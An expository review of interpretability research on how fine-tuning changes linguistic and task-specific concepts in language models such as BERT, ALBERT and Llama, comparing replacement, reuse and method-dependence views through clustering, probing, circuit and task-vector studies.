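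The team set the threshold for a match at 95 percent and ignored clusters with five or fewer different words, since small clusters match too easily. For example, a cluster containing only "bad" and "worse" is bound to match "adjective".

They compared the fine-tuned model's clusters with the base model's clusters, with linguistic categories and with the task labels. In the comparison with the base model, one cluster matches another if at least 95 percent of its words also occur in the other. For example, a 20-word cluster in the fine-tuned model matches a base model cluster that contains 19 of those words. Because only membership counts, a group of vectors can move to a different region and still match, as long as the group stays together.

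After sentiment training, the overlap between the fine-tuned and base models was highest in the lower layers and fell to almost zero in the top layers. In the embedding layer it was 52 percent for BERT, 46 percent for XLM-RoBERTa and 38 percent for ALBERT. Some clusters from the upper layers of the base XLM-RoBERTa reappeared in lower layers of the fine-tuned model. This resembles the downward shift of neurons that the team found in RoBERTa and XLNet a year earlier.

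It's hard to tell how much of the missing overlap comes from fine-tuning. The 2021 probes showed no loss in the lower layers of BERT after sentiment training, yet about half the clusters in its embedding layer had no match. Some of that is probably due to the clustering, which can assign words differently after small changes in the vectors. The problem may be worse in the upper layers, where clusters rarely recur in other layers even without fine-tuning. When the team compared the layers of each base model with one another, up to 40 percent of clusters overlapped in the layers up to the fifth, but fewer than 10 percent did higher up. Comparing two copies of BERT given the same sentiment training with different random seeds would show how much overlap to expect, but the study has no such control.

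### The loss of linguistic clusters

The comparison with linguistic categories is easier to interpret because it does not depend on matching one set of clusters with another. In the base models, clusters that match a part of speech occur throughout the network. After sentiment training, they remain only in the lower and middle layers. The following table shows the percentage of clusters across all layers of each model that matched each type of category before and after sentiment training.

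| Type of category | BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 17.6 → 11.2 | 20.6 → 15.1 | 20.4 → 4.1 |
| Semantic tags | 23.5 → 17.0 | 22.6 → 18.0 | 27.3 → 5.3 |
| Phrase chunks | 27.3 → 21.4 | 22.1 → 19.9 | 32.6 → 8.2 |
| CCG supertags | 20.6 → 15.1 | 17.9 → 15.2 | 25.6 → 4.1 |

Every figure falls, with the smallest drop, a tenth, in XLM-RoBERTa's phrase clusters. BERT loses about a third of its part-of-speech clusters and ALBERT loses four-fifths. Durrani and colleagues found the same pattern after training on MNLI and on hate speech.

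The percentages are probably too low. The team annotated the text with BERT-based taggers that were 95.2 to 96.9 percent accurate, so the taggers' error rate was close to the 5 percent of mismatches that the threshold allows. A few tagging mistakes could make a cluster of only past-tense verbs miss the threshold. But these mistakes affect the base and fine-tuned models alike, so they are unlikely to explain the decline.

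The best argument for the replacement view is the contrast between BERT fine-tuned for sentiment and BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging. In the final layers, fewer than 5 percent of clusters matched a part of speech after sentiment training, compared with about 84 percent after part-of-speech training. Both models started from the same parameters, so further training alone doesn't explain why the sentiment model lost its linguistic clusters. These layers appear to reorganise around the distinctions in the labels.

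The two kinds of training also differ in how many labels they use. A tagger must label every word, so training acts directly on every representation in the final layer. A sentiment classifier produces one label per sentence, usually from CLS. Some of the gap between 5 and 84 percent could come from this difference rather than the content of the labels. A task that labels every word with something other than grammar, such as whether it is part of a quotation, would help separate the two explanations.

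Sharma and colleagues found a similar but much weaker contrast in CodeBERT, a model of computer code. Before fine-tuning, 314 of the 350 clusters in its last layer matched a syntactic category at the 95 percent threshold. The number rose to 338 after the model was trained to label the syntactic role of each token, but fell to 292 after training to detect compilation errors and to 273 after training to recognise the programming language. Training to recognise the programming language also reduced the number of syntactic categories with a matching cluster from 36 to 21.

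These changes go in the same direction as the 2022 results, but 78 percent of CodeBERT's clusters still matched a syntactic category after the training that affected them most. Syntax may be more useful for telling Java from Python than parts of speech are for judging a film review. Surface patterns declined more in this case, with the share of clusters whose members have a common suffix falling from 31 to 9 percent.

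### Clusters that follow the task's labels

The replacement view holds that linguistic clusters are lost and that task-specific clusters take their place. To test the second claim, Durrani and colleagues applied the same 95 percent threshold to the sentiment labels, and counted a cluster as neutral if it matched neither "positive" nor "negative".

In the base models, every cluster in every layer was neutral. After sentiment training, positive and negative clusters appeared in the final layers. Negative clusters dominated the last two layers of BERT, while positive ones were more common in ALBERT. Toxic and non-toxic clusters appeared after training on hate speech. The team used the same sentences before and after fine-tuning, so the change must come from the models.

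The base models may still have grouped negative words together. In a set of film reviews, even a cluster like the one with "cripple" and "distort" in the base version of BERT would usually count as neutral, because harsh words also occur in favourable reviews, as "uneven" does in the spoof review. A cluster reaches 95 percent only if the representations of its words reflect the label of the whole sentence. Fine-tuning probably adds this information, so that by the last layers the representation of "uneven" in a favourable review has more in common with those of other words from favourable reviews than it did before fine-tuning.

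The polarised clusters may also be somewhat purer than they would be on new text, because the team clustered the same labelled sentences used to fine-tune the models.

The MNLI results are a serious difficulty for the replacement view. After training on MNLI, the linguistic clusters declined as they did for the other tasks, but the team found no clusters associated with the labels. One possible reason is that single words often indicate the sentiment or toxicity of a text, whereas MNLI depends on the relation between two sentences. "Sleeping" does not indicate a contradiction unless the other sentence says the same person is awake. The team suggested that a matching function would have to consider both sentences together. They also pointed out that their method finds only groups of words, while a model might learn phrases to solve a task.

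Either explanation could be right, but neither shows that task-specific concepts are present. For MNLI, the evidence is that linguistic clusters become rarer and clusters of an unknown kind replace them.

Durrani and colleagues also tested whether a model with more negative clusters would be biased towards negative predictions. They ran the three sentiment models on 37,000 random sentences. BERT predicted negative sentiment for 69.5 percent, XLM-RoBERTa for 67.4 percent and ALBERT for 64.4 percent. This order weakly matches the number of negative clusters in each model. But the differences are small, and ALBERT predicted mostly negative sentiment despite having more positive than negative clusters. The team did not consider the results clear evidence of a link.

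### Putting a word in front of the sentence

The team then tested whether words from the polarised clusters could change a model's predictions. They took sentences that the model classified as negative, put a single word from a positive cluster in front of each one, and counted how often the prediction became positive. They did the same in the opposite direction and for toxicity. For a cluster C and a set of sentences S,

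flip rate = (number of predictions that change) ÷ (|C| × |S|)

where |C| is the number of words in the cluster and |S| is the number of sentences. With 20 words and 500 sentences there are 10,000 combinations, so a flip rate of 43 percent means that 4,300 predictions changed.

The team measured the flip rate of every polarised cluster on a small held-out set. For each label, they then averaged the test-set flip rates of the top five clusters in each of layers 10, 11 and 12. The table gives the lowest and highest of the three averages, in percent.

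| Change in prediction | BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | 41.2–43.6 | 41.7–43.0 | 69.2–77.2 |
| Negative to positive | 41.0–44.7 | 29.7–33.7 | 69.6–74.2 |
| Non-toxic to toxic | 41.5–65.2 | 38.9–69.0 | 65.4–91.5 |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 6.7–11.2 | 7.2–9.6 | 0.0 |

Adding one word, which doesn't have to fit the grammar of the sentence, changed the sentiment models' predictions in roughly 30 to 77 percent of cases. Durrani and colleagues concluded that the models are fragile and rely heavily on individual words. That seems right for sentiment, especially for ALBERT.

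However, the rates describe the most effective clusters rather than typical ones, and the study does not compare the clusters' words with random words or words from an ordinary sentiment dictionary. "Dreadful" might flip a prediction just as often if it did not belong to a polarised cluster. The test also changes the input, not the representations, so it shows that the words influence the prediction but not that the clusters do.

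In hate speech detection, adding a word from a toxic cluster often made the model label a harmless post as toxic, up to 91.5 percent of the time in ALBERT. Adding a word from a non-toxic cluster rarely had the opposite effect, and never did in ALBERT. Part of this asymmetry is reasonable. Some of the toxic clusters consist of slurs, and putting a slur in front of a harmless post may well make it offensive, whereas a hateful post is still hateful with a friendly word in front of it. The asymmetry is therefore not necessarily a sign of a bad classifier.

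The dataset probably contributes as well. Mathew and colleagues had annotators highlight the words that justified each hateful or offensive label. Three of the highlighted words appear in 30 percent of hateful posts, and another three appear in 47 percent of offensive posts, so a model can learn a good deal about toxicity from a few words. No comparable word makes a post harmless, and the annotators had nothing to highlight in normal posts. But Mathew and colleagues collected all the posts using a list of suspect terms, so many of the normal posts must contain them too. A model that reacted to these terms alone would often be wrong on this dataset.

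### Why ALBERT changed most

ALBERT loses the most linguistic clusters and has the highest flip rates in most comparisons. Its clusters overlap with those of its base model only in the first two or three layers, and clusters that match parts of speech survive only in the first two. Positive and negative clusters appear from layer 3 onwards, much earlier than in the other models.

The likely cause is that all 12 of ALBERT's layers use the same parameters, a design Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ALBERT* to save memory. The base version has 12 million parameters, compared with 108 million for BERT. Fine-tuning can change BERT's top layers and leave the lower ones mostly as they were. In ALBERT, an update that makes the last layer better at separating positive from negative sentences also changes the third layer, because they share weights. Durrani and colleagues suggest that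 ALBERT therefore has less room to preserve what it learned in pre-training.

This explanation fits the early appearance of polarised clusters well, but it doesn't account for ALBERT also having the lowest overlap in the embedding layer, which has its own parameters. A direct test would be to fine-tune two otherwise identical models, one with shared weights and one without. Lan and colleagues trained both kinds for their own comparisons, so the experiment is feasible.

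If the explanation is correct, ALBERT's results suggest that a model doesn't need many part-of-speech clusters to classify sentiment, since ALBERT still performed the task with 80 percent fewer of them. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa kept most of theirs, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't remove linguistic clusters where the task doesn't require changing the weights.

### Evidence from larger models

BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT are small and old by the standards of 2026. The memory needed for clustering also limited the 2022 method to small and medium-sized datasets. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* has since eased this limit, using about as much computation as K-means. Recent research on larger models supports part of the replacement view, although it uses different measures.

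*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with versions their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. A value of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. In the largest model, similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then dropped to about 0.94 in the final layer. The average representation also moved much further in the last five layers than in any lower layer.

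The location of the change agrees with the results for BERT. Zhao and colleagues argue that new information overwrites existing features in the top layers, but a similarity as high as 0.94 suggests that most of the overall arrangement remains even if they are right. Following instructions is also a much broader task than sorting reviews, and may require a model to keep more of its linguistic information.

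In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied four models with up to 7 billion parameters on tasks that included sentiment classification on SST-2. To see how much task information each layer contained, they applied the model's output head to each layer's representations and checked the predictions. Fine-tuning improved these predictions mostly in the later layers. It also changed the smaller models more. Attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, shifted far more in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. The extensive reorganisation in BERT-size models may therefore be partly due to their size.

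Li and colleagues also estimated which components the fine-tuned models depend on for their answers, by masking the words that carried the sentiment and tracing the effect through the network. The layers with the most important components were largely not the layers that had changed most, so upper layers can change a great deal without contributing most to the models' answers.

Neither of these 2026 studies matched representations with parts of speech or looked for clusters that follow the labels, so they confirm where models change but not which concepts replace which. Probes also show a less dramatic change than clusters do. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), part-of-speech probes generally became more accurate in the later layers after further training.

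## The view that a model reuses what pre-training taught it

If part-of-speech probes can become more accurate after further training, a model may not have to lose linguistic concepts to learn a task. Fine-tuning might mostly select and strengthen what the base model already represents. One good reason to expect this is that SST-2 is tiny compared with the text used to pre-train BERT, so it can teach the model little more English. Engineers also usually fine-tune with a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) that is ten to a thousand times lower than in pre-training. And predicting text already requires some information about sentiment, because sentiment affects which words are likely to follow "I loved this film, it was".

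### Probing BERT after three tasks

The classic evidence for this view comes from Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They compared the base version of BERT with copies fine-tuned on MNLI and two other tasks:

- SQuAD gives the model a question and a Wikipedia passage, and the model has to mark the words in the passage that answer it.
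- Dependency parsing asks which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the spoof review, "uneven" depends on "spoof".

The team froze each model and trained small networks, called edge probes, to predict eight linguistic properties from its representations. They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. For comparison, they probed a BERT with random weights. The table gives the base model's score and how much each other model's score differs from it.

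| Property | Base BERT | Random weights | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase types | 84.35 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Dependency relations | 95.45 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Types of named entity | 96.19 | −9.97 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.87 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
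| Coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | 95.72 | −6.15 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Proto-roles (such as whether someone acted on purpose) | 84.61 | −12.21 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
| Relations between nouns | 79.50 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Fine-tuning the same base model again changed the scores by about 0.7 points in either direction, and 13 of the 24 changes after fine-tuning are no larger than that. Merchant and colleagues call all the effects comparable to this noise, which slightly overstates the case. The largest loss in the table, 2.90 points for semantic roles after SQuAD training, is about four times the noise. It is still only about a fifth of the 15.04 points lost on the same test with random weights. Fine-tuning seems to have removed a small amount of linguistic information and left most of it readable.

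The table has one score per model, so a loss in a few layers might not be visible. The team also used structural probes, which can be compared layer by layer. A structural probe learns a matrix B that makes the distance between two words' representations reflect how many steps apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the representations of the two words. A similar probe predicts how deep each word is in the tree. After training on MNLI and SQuAD, the predicted distances and depths still ranked words almost as well as before. The trees reconstructed from them were somewhat less accurate, mainly in the last layer. After training on parsing, the probes improved from about layer 5 upwards.

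### How much of BERT has to change

Merchant and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to measure how much fine-tuning changed BERT's representations overall. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens, once in the base model and once in the fine-tuned model. The correlation between the two sets of similarities measures how well fine-tuning preserved the tokens' arrangement, and a correlation of 1 means the pattern is the same.

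On sentences from Wikipedia, the correlation for the MNLI model was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model closely resembled the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The changes may be concentrated in the top layers partly as a side effect of training, which tends to make the largest updates in the layers closest to the output.

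To test how much change the tasks require, the team then froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the ones above. MNLI accuracy didn't fall significantly until the frozen part reached the last two layers. SQuAD performance fell significantly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance fell soonest. In a separate experiment, they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers were enough to come close to the full model's accuracy on MNLI, and five on SQuAD.

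These results support the reuse view, but Merchant and colleagues conclude that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing. A task that a three-layer model can nearly solve may not be a good test of how much a harder task would change a model.

Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI or SQuAD changed its representations of Wikipedia sentences much less than its representations of text from the task itself. The difference was similar when the researchers used single sentences from the tasks instead of pairs, so the input format doesn't explain it. A fine-tuned BERT evidently keeps most of its old way of representing ordinary text and mainly changes how it represents the kind of text it was fine-tuned on.

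This may also reconcile some of the evidence for reuse with the evidence for replacement. Durrani and colleagues found that linguistic clusters had disappeared from the upper layers, but they clustered each task's own training data, where Merchant and colleagues would predict the largest change. Clustering Wikipedia sentences in the same fine-tuned models would show whether the linguistic clusters remain for other text.

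### Sentiment in models trained only to predict text

The reuse view would be more convincing if a model already had a concept that looks task-specific before it was trained on that task. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for representations of sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which had been trained only to predict text.

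They filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either words of praise or words of criticism, then recorded the representations of the adjectives. The simplest way to find a sentiment direction is to subtract one average from the other:

d = average for positive adjectives − average for negative adjectives

The team also tried four other methods, including K-means with two clusters, which did not use the labels, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction that most effectively changes the model's output. In the first layer of the small GPT-2, the directions from the five methods had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, compared with at most 0.024 for a random direction. The agreement is impressive, but K-means was likely to separate the adjectives by sentiment because the team had picked ones that differed mainly in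 sentiment.

The direction also worked on text outside the template. The team selected the tokens with the most extreme values in a large collection of web text, and GPT-4 agreed with the direction's classification of them as positive or negative 78 to 89 percent of the time. The direction also responded to context, which a fixed list of positive and negative words could not do. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" is negative in the early layers of GPT-2 and positive by layer 10. With the K-means direction, 96 percent of the negated words the team tested reversed in this way.

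To find out whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran it on two sentences with opposite sentiment and exchanged only the part of the representation that lies along d. If x is the original vector, y is the vector at the same position in the other sentence and d has length 1, the new vector is

x′ = x + ((y − x) · d)d

This changes the sentiment coordinate and leaves all orthogonal components unchanged. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, using the DAS direction reversed every prediction on the template sentences. On real film reviews it reversed 53.5 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the K-means direction and 0.6 percent for a random one. The concept is therefore real and affects the output, but one direction in one layer contains only part of what the model uses to judge real reviews. The large gap between the methods is also a reason not to treat any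 of these directions as definitive. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction would split into several more specific kinds of sentiment.

Later work supports the general result but qualifies it. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) found that sentiment directions capture patterns that generalise, but that the assumption of a straight line is only approximately true. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that the larger LLaMA models also have sentiment information, mostly in the middle layers.

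A model can thus have a concept like "positive" before it has any sentiment labels to predict. Fine-tuning could make the concept task-specific just by connecting it to the label. But Tigges and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, so they did not show that a sentiment classifier keeps using the direction from its base model. To test that, one could extract the direction before fine-tuning, then delete it from the fine-tuned model.

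### The same circuit before and after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) followed a mechanism for entity tracking from a base model into its fine-tuned versions. In their task, a prompt describes seven boxes with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and the model has to complete "Box F contains the". They compared the base model Llama-7B with Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations with users, and with Goat and FLoat, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic. Arithmetic training improved entity tracking considerably, although it didn't include the box task.

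The team looked for a circuit, a set of components that can do the task by itself. They focused on attention heads, which move information from one token to another. They replaced the signals between pairs of heads with signals from a scrambled prompt and kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the correct answer. Pruning left 72 heads, which they then tested in all four models, replacing every other head's output with an average.

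| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small add-on matrices only | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without add-on matrices | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads reached at most 1 percent. In both arithmetic models, the heads found in the base model were more accurate than the whole base model, so fine-tuning must have improved a mechanism that already existed.

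The heads in the circuit mostly keep track of positions. Some find the position of the sentence about the right box, others pass this position to the last token, and the final group uses it to find the object. The groups had the same roles in all four models. Prakash and colleagues inserted the outputs of individual groups in the arithmetic models into Llama-7B as it read the same prompt. The outputs of the final group raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, which is not very surprising because those heads have nearly finished the task. The outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped a lot. This result is more informative because Llama-7B still had to use the position to find the object, and it could do so only if the two models represent positions in a compatible way.

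Fine-tuning enlarged the circuit as well as improving it. When the team searched for circuits directly in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so it is fair to call the mechanism strengthened, but not unchanged. The team studied only one task, entity tracking, and training on labelled examples of that task might have changed the circuit more than training on arithmetic did.

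### A wrapper around existing abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small artificial tasks so they would know exactly what a model had learned in pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin transformation, or wrapper, to an ability the model already has. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

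In one experiment, researchers pre-trained a model to count the letter "a" in a string, with very little practice at counting "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. When the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons made the model count "a" again, and its performance on the new task fell. A linear probe could also still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's representations.

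The team confirmed this by fine-tuning the models back towards the original task. Models whose old ability was truly useful for the new task recovered it within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000, only about a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had never learned to count "a".

Jain and colleagues also trained models on short children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After 30 steps of training to bring the twists back, 44 to 88 percent of their stories had one, compared with 31 percent for a model that had seen no twists in pre-training. But some of the fine-tuned models had never really stopped, and still put twists in up to 69 percent of their stories before the reverse training began. A fairer comparison uses the two versions that started at 12 percent, the same as the comparison model. They reached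 44 and 56 percent after 30 steps, which is still faster than the comparison model, but by a smaller margin than the full range suggests.

This research supports the reuse view under certain conditions. Larger learning rates changed the models more deeply. Models with little practice at counting "b" learned to do it properly only if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed. Reuse is also not always desirable, because fine-tuning selects whatever existing ability fits the training examples, and this may be the wrong one. Jain and colleagues point out that a model asked to continue a film review could rely on its ability to recognise negative words instead of sentiment. It would then go wrong on a review that calls a film "not bad".

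Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the base model in a much larger model. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, they examined why a 7-billion-parameter model trained on long chains of reasoning often writes "wait" and reconsiders its answer. They built small add-on networks that reproduce what the training changed, and traced this behavior to about 2.5 percent of the networks' features. These features mostly respond to information that was already in the base model. However, the method identifies changes in computation and cannot establish whether the representations behind them were also in the base model.

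### Tasks set by a prompt

Tasks set by a prompt are a natural place to look for reuse because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Two studies from 2023 found that a few examples in a prompt produce a vector that represents the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". To get a vector that did not depend on the question, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the representation of the last arrow at a middle layer, which they called a task vector. They then gave the model "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's representation at the same layer with the task vector.

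Across 18 simple tasks, several models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80 to 90 percent of their accuracy when they were given the vector instead of the examples. With neither, they kept 10 to 20 percent. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list and the inserted vector came from prompts that showed how to pick the first, the model gave the first item 78 percent of the time.

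Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted something similar from attention heads. They scrambled the answers in a prompt, so that the model could no longer tell what the task was, and restored the normal output of one head at a time to see which heads brought back the right answer. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads:

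v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₙ

For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, n was 10. The team added this vector to the representation of the last token in prompts without examples. On questions that GPT-J could answer given ten examples, the vector raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. In the largest version of Llama 2, average accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences unlike the original prompts.

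Both vectors are better understood as instructions to use concepts than as concepts. The same antonym vector produces a different answer for each input word. Todd and colleagues also found that adding a function vector in the late layers had much less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that the vector starts a computation that later layers carry out. A task-specific concept, as defined for fine-tuned models, corresponds to one label, such as "positive", while a task vector corresponds to the whole task, such as "judge the sentiment". A model that classifies reviews from a prompt would need both a task vector and task-specific concepts.

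Researchers are still working out what these vectors contain. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats function vectors and task vectors as alternative accounts of how a model encodes a task, with function vectors based on a few important heads and task vectors on the whole representation at a token. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), the two kinds seemed to capture similar information, mostly at the token just before the answer, but function vectors did not work on Gemma 3 models without examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector works like a single representative example, which would make it less abstract than "instruction" suggests. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that task vectors can form in small models trained from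 scratch on synthetic data such as linear regression. Evidence that a model is reusing what it knows about language therefore has to come from the concepts a task vector brings into use, since finding the vector is not enough.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) isolated one such concept. The prompts paired cities with the capitals of their countries, as in "Sydney, Canberra", without naming the countries. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one pair of attention heads represented the missing country. The team copied these heads' output from a prompt pairing universities with telephone codes into one pairing cities with capitals. If the first prompt was about a Swiss university and the second about a British city, the model should favour "Bern", which was the correct answer to neither prompt. At least 73 percent of the time, the expected capital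 moved into the model's top ten predictions, usually from a rank in the hundreds or thousands.

The heads must therefore encode "Switzerland" independently of whether the task is to name a capital or a telephone code. Other heads, in deeper layers, turn the country into the kind of answer shown in the examples. This is probably the clearest case of a model representing a general concept separately from a task, although a country is world knowledge rather than a linguistic category. The circuit was weaker and noisier in the version with 2 billion parameters, so models as small as BERT may not show the same separation.

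### Why a frozen model does worse

If a base model already has the concepts a task needs, freezing it and training only a small output layer should be enough. But Merchant and colleagues cite Peters and colleagues (2019), who showed that this makes performance worse. Anyone who holds the reuse view has to explain why.

One explanation is that the pre-trained model has the information, but not where the output layer can use it. A BERT classifier reads only CLS, which is a poor summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. The base model could represent the sentiment of every adjective in a review even if CLS contained little of that information. Fine-tuning the top layers would then mostly teach them to collect what the lower layers had already computed. This fits the finding that MNLI needs changes only near the top of BERT. It also fits the results of *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, in which probes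 on the best layers of frozen models detected sentiment up to 14 percent more accurately than prompting did, and the last token was not always the most informative. To test this explanation, researchers could compare a fully fine-tuned model with a frozen one whose classifier can read every token at every layer. If the frozen model performed as well, the problem would be access to the information.

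Dependency parsing is harder to explain as reuse. Its labels apply to individual words, so nothing has to be collected at CLS, and probes already find a lot of grammar in the base model. If reuse were enough, parsing should need the least change of the three tasks, but it needed the most. Fine-tuning also improved the probes' scores, by 4.35 points for phrase types, so the model represented grammar more accurately. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a whole tree takes several more layers of processing, but they leave the question open. For parsing, at least, fine-tuning seems to have done more than make existing information easier to reach.

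## The view that the boundary depends on the definition and the method

A third view is that there is no fact about which concepts are linguistic and which belong to the task, and that the answer depends on how researchers define the categories and which tool they use to look for concepts. The replacement and reuse views differ on what fine-tuning does to linguistic concepts, but both rest on the assumption that there is such a fact.

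### Concepts that fit both descriptions

A linguist could define "adjectives of praise" as a semantic class without mentioning film reviews, but the class is also one of the best cues to the label "positive" in SST-2, a film-review dataset. A cluster containing "hilarious", "superb" and "charming" would fit both descriptions, and the vectors would not determine which one is correct.

The linguistic categories that Durrani and colleagues used overlap with sentiment. Their 73 semantic tags include "comparative negative" ("less", "worse") and "superlative negative" ("worst", "least"). "Less" is not a criticism, but "worse" and "worst" usually are, so a cluster of such words from unfavourable reviews could match both a semantic tag and the negative label. The matching function compares a cluster with each set of categories separately, so this cluster would count towards both. A cluster can therefore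 become task-specific and still be linguistic. This can't happen often with parts of speech in the final layers of BERT, where few clusters still matched a part of speech after sentiment training, but it could be more common in the middle layers.

Even a base model's clusters can have several properties, as the superlatives ending in "-est" did. Dalvi and colleagues also describe a cluster of German footballers' first names that all occur at the start of a sentence. Their scheme gives it a separate label for each of these four properties. If spelling, grammar and meaning can all describe the same group, a task label could be one more description. It may then make more sense to ask how much of the grouping each property explains than which kind of concept the group represents.

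### When a cluster counts as positive

Durrani and colleagues call a cluster positive if at least 95 percent of its tokens come from positive sentences, whatever the tokens are. Suppose the upper layers of a fine-tuned model spread the sentence's label to all of its tokens. The representations of "the", "of" and "is" from favourable reviews would move closer together and away from those of the same words in unfavourable reviews. They could form a "positive" cluster, although these words express no sentiment. The cluster would show that the model encodes information about the label, but not that it has learned a concept such as praise.

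This is only an argument, since Durrani and colleagues did not report how many function words their polarised clusters contain. Counting them would be a simple test. If function words were as common in polarised clusters as in neutral ones, the label would probably have spread to every token. Researchers could also put "hilarious", a word from a positive cluster, in an unfavourable review and see which cluster its new representation is closest to. If that cluster is negative, the clusters reflect the sentiment of the sentence rather than that of the word.

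MNLI provides a partial test of whether fine-tuning always spreads an example's label to every token. If it did, clusters that follow the labels should have appeared in MNLI too, since every token there also comes from a labeled example. Durrani and colleagues found none. Sentiment models might still spread the label, but fine-tuning doesn't seem to do this automatically.

A small cluster could also count as positive by luck. The smallest clusters that Durrani and colleagues counted have six tokens, and all six have to be positive to reach 95 percent. Assuming that 55 percent of tokens come from positive sentences, the probability for six random tokens is

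0.55⁶ ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percent. If all 600 clusters in a layer were this small, about 17 would be positive by chance and about 5 would be negative. With 20 tokens, at least 19 must be positive, which happens by chance only about once in 9,000 clusters.

The calculation treats every token as an independent draw, but a cluster may contain several tokens from the same sentence. If 20 tokens came in roughly equal numbers from only six sentences, the probability would again be 2.8 percent. Chance results are therefore more likely in large clusters than the calculation implies.

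Chance does not explain the results well, because it should have produced polarised clusters in the base models too, and they had none. This does not rule out the argument about function words, because a label that spreads to every token would also appear only after fine-tuning.

### Features that change from run to run

Sparse autoencoders have the advantage of allowing for overlapping concepts. But the features they find depend partly on the random numbers that training starts from, so they may not show which concepts a model really has.

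Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had about 32,000 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

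Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still made sense to a reader. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who saw only the second run might have concluded that the model had no such concept. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

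If researchers train separate sparse autoencoders on a base model and its fine-tuned version, more than half the features might differ even if fine-tuning changed nothing. Crosscoders need only one training run for both models, but they can also make a feature look new when both models have it.

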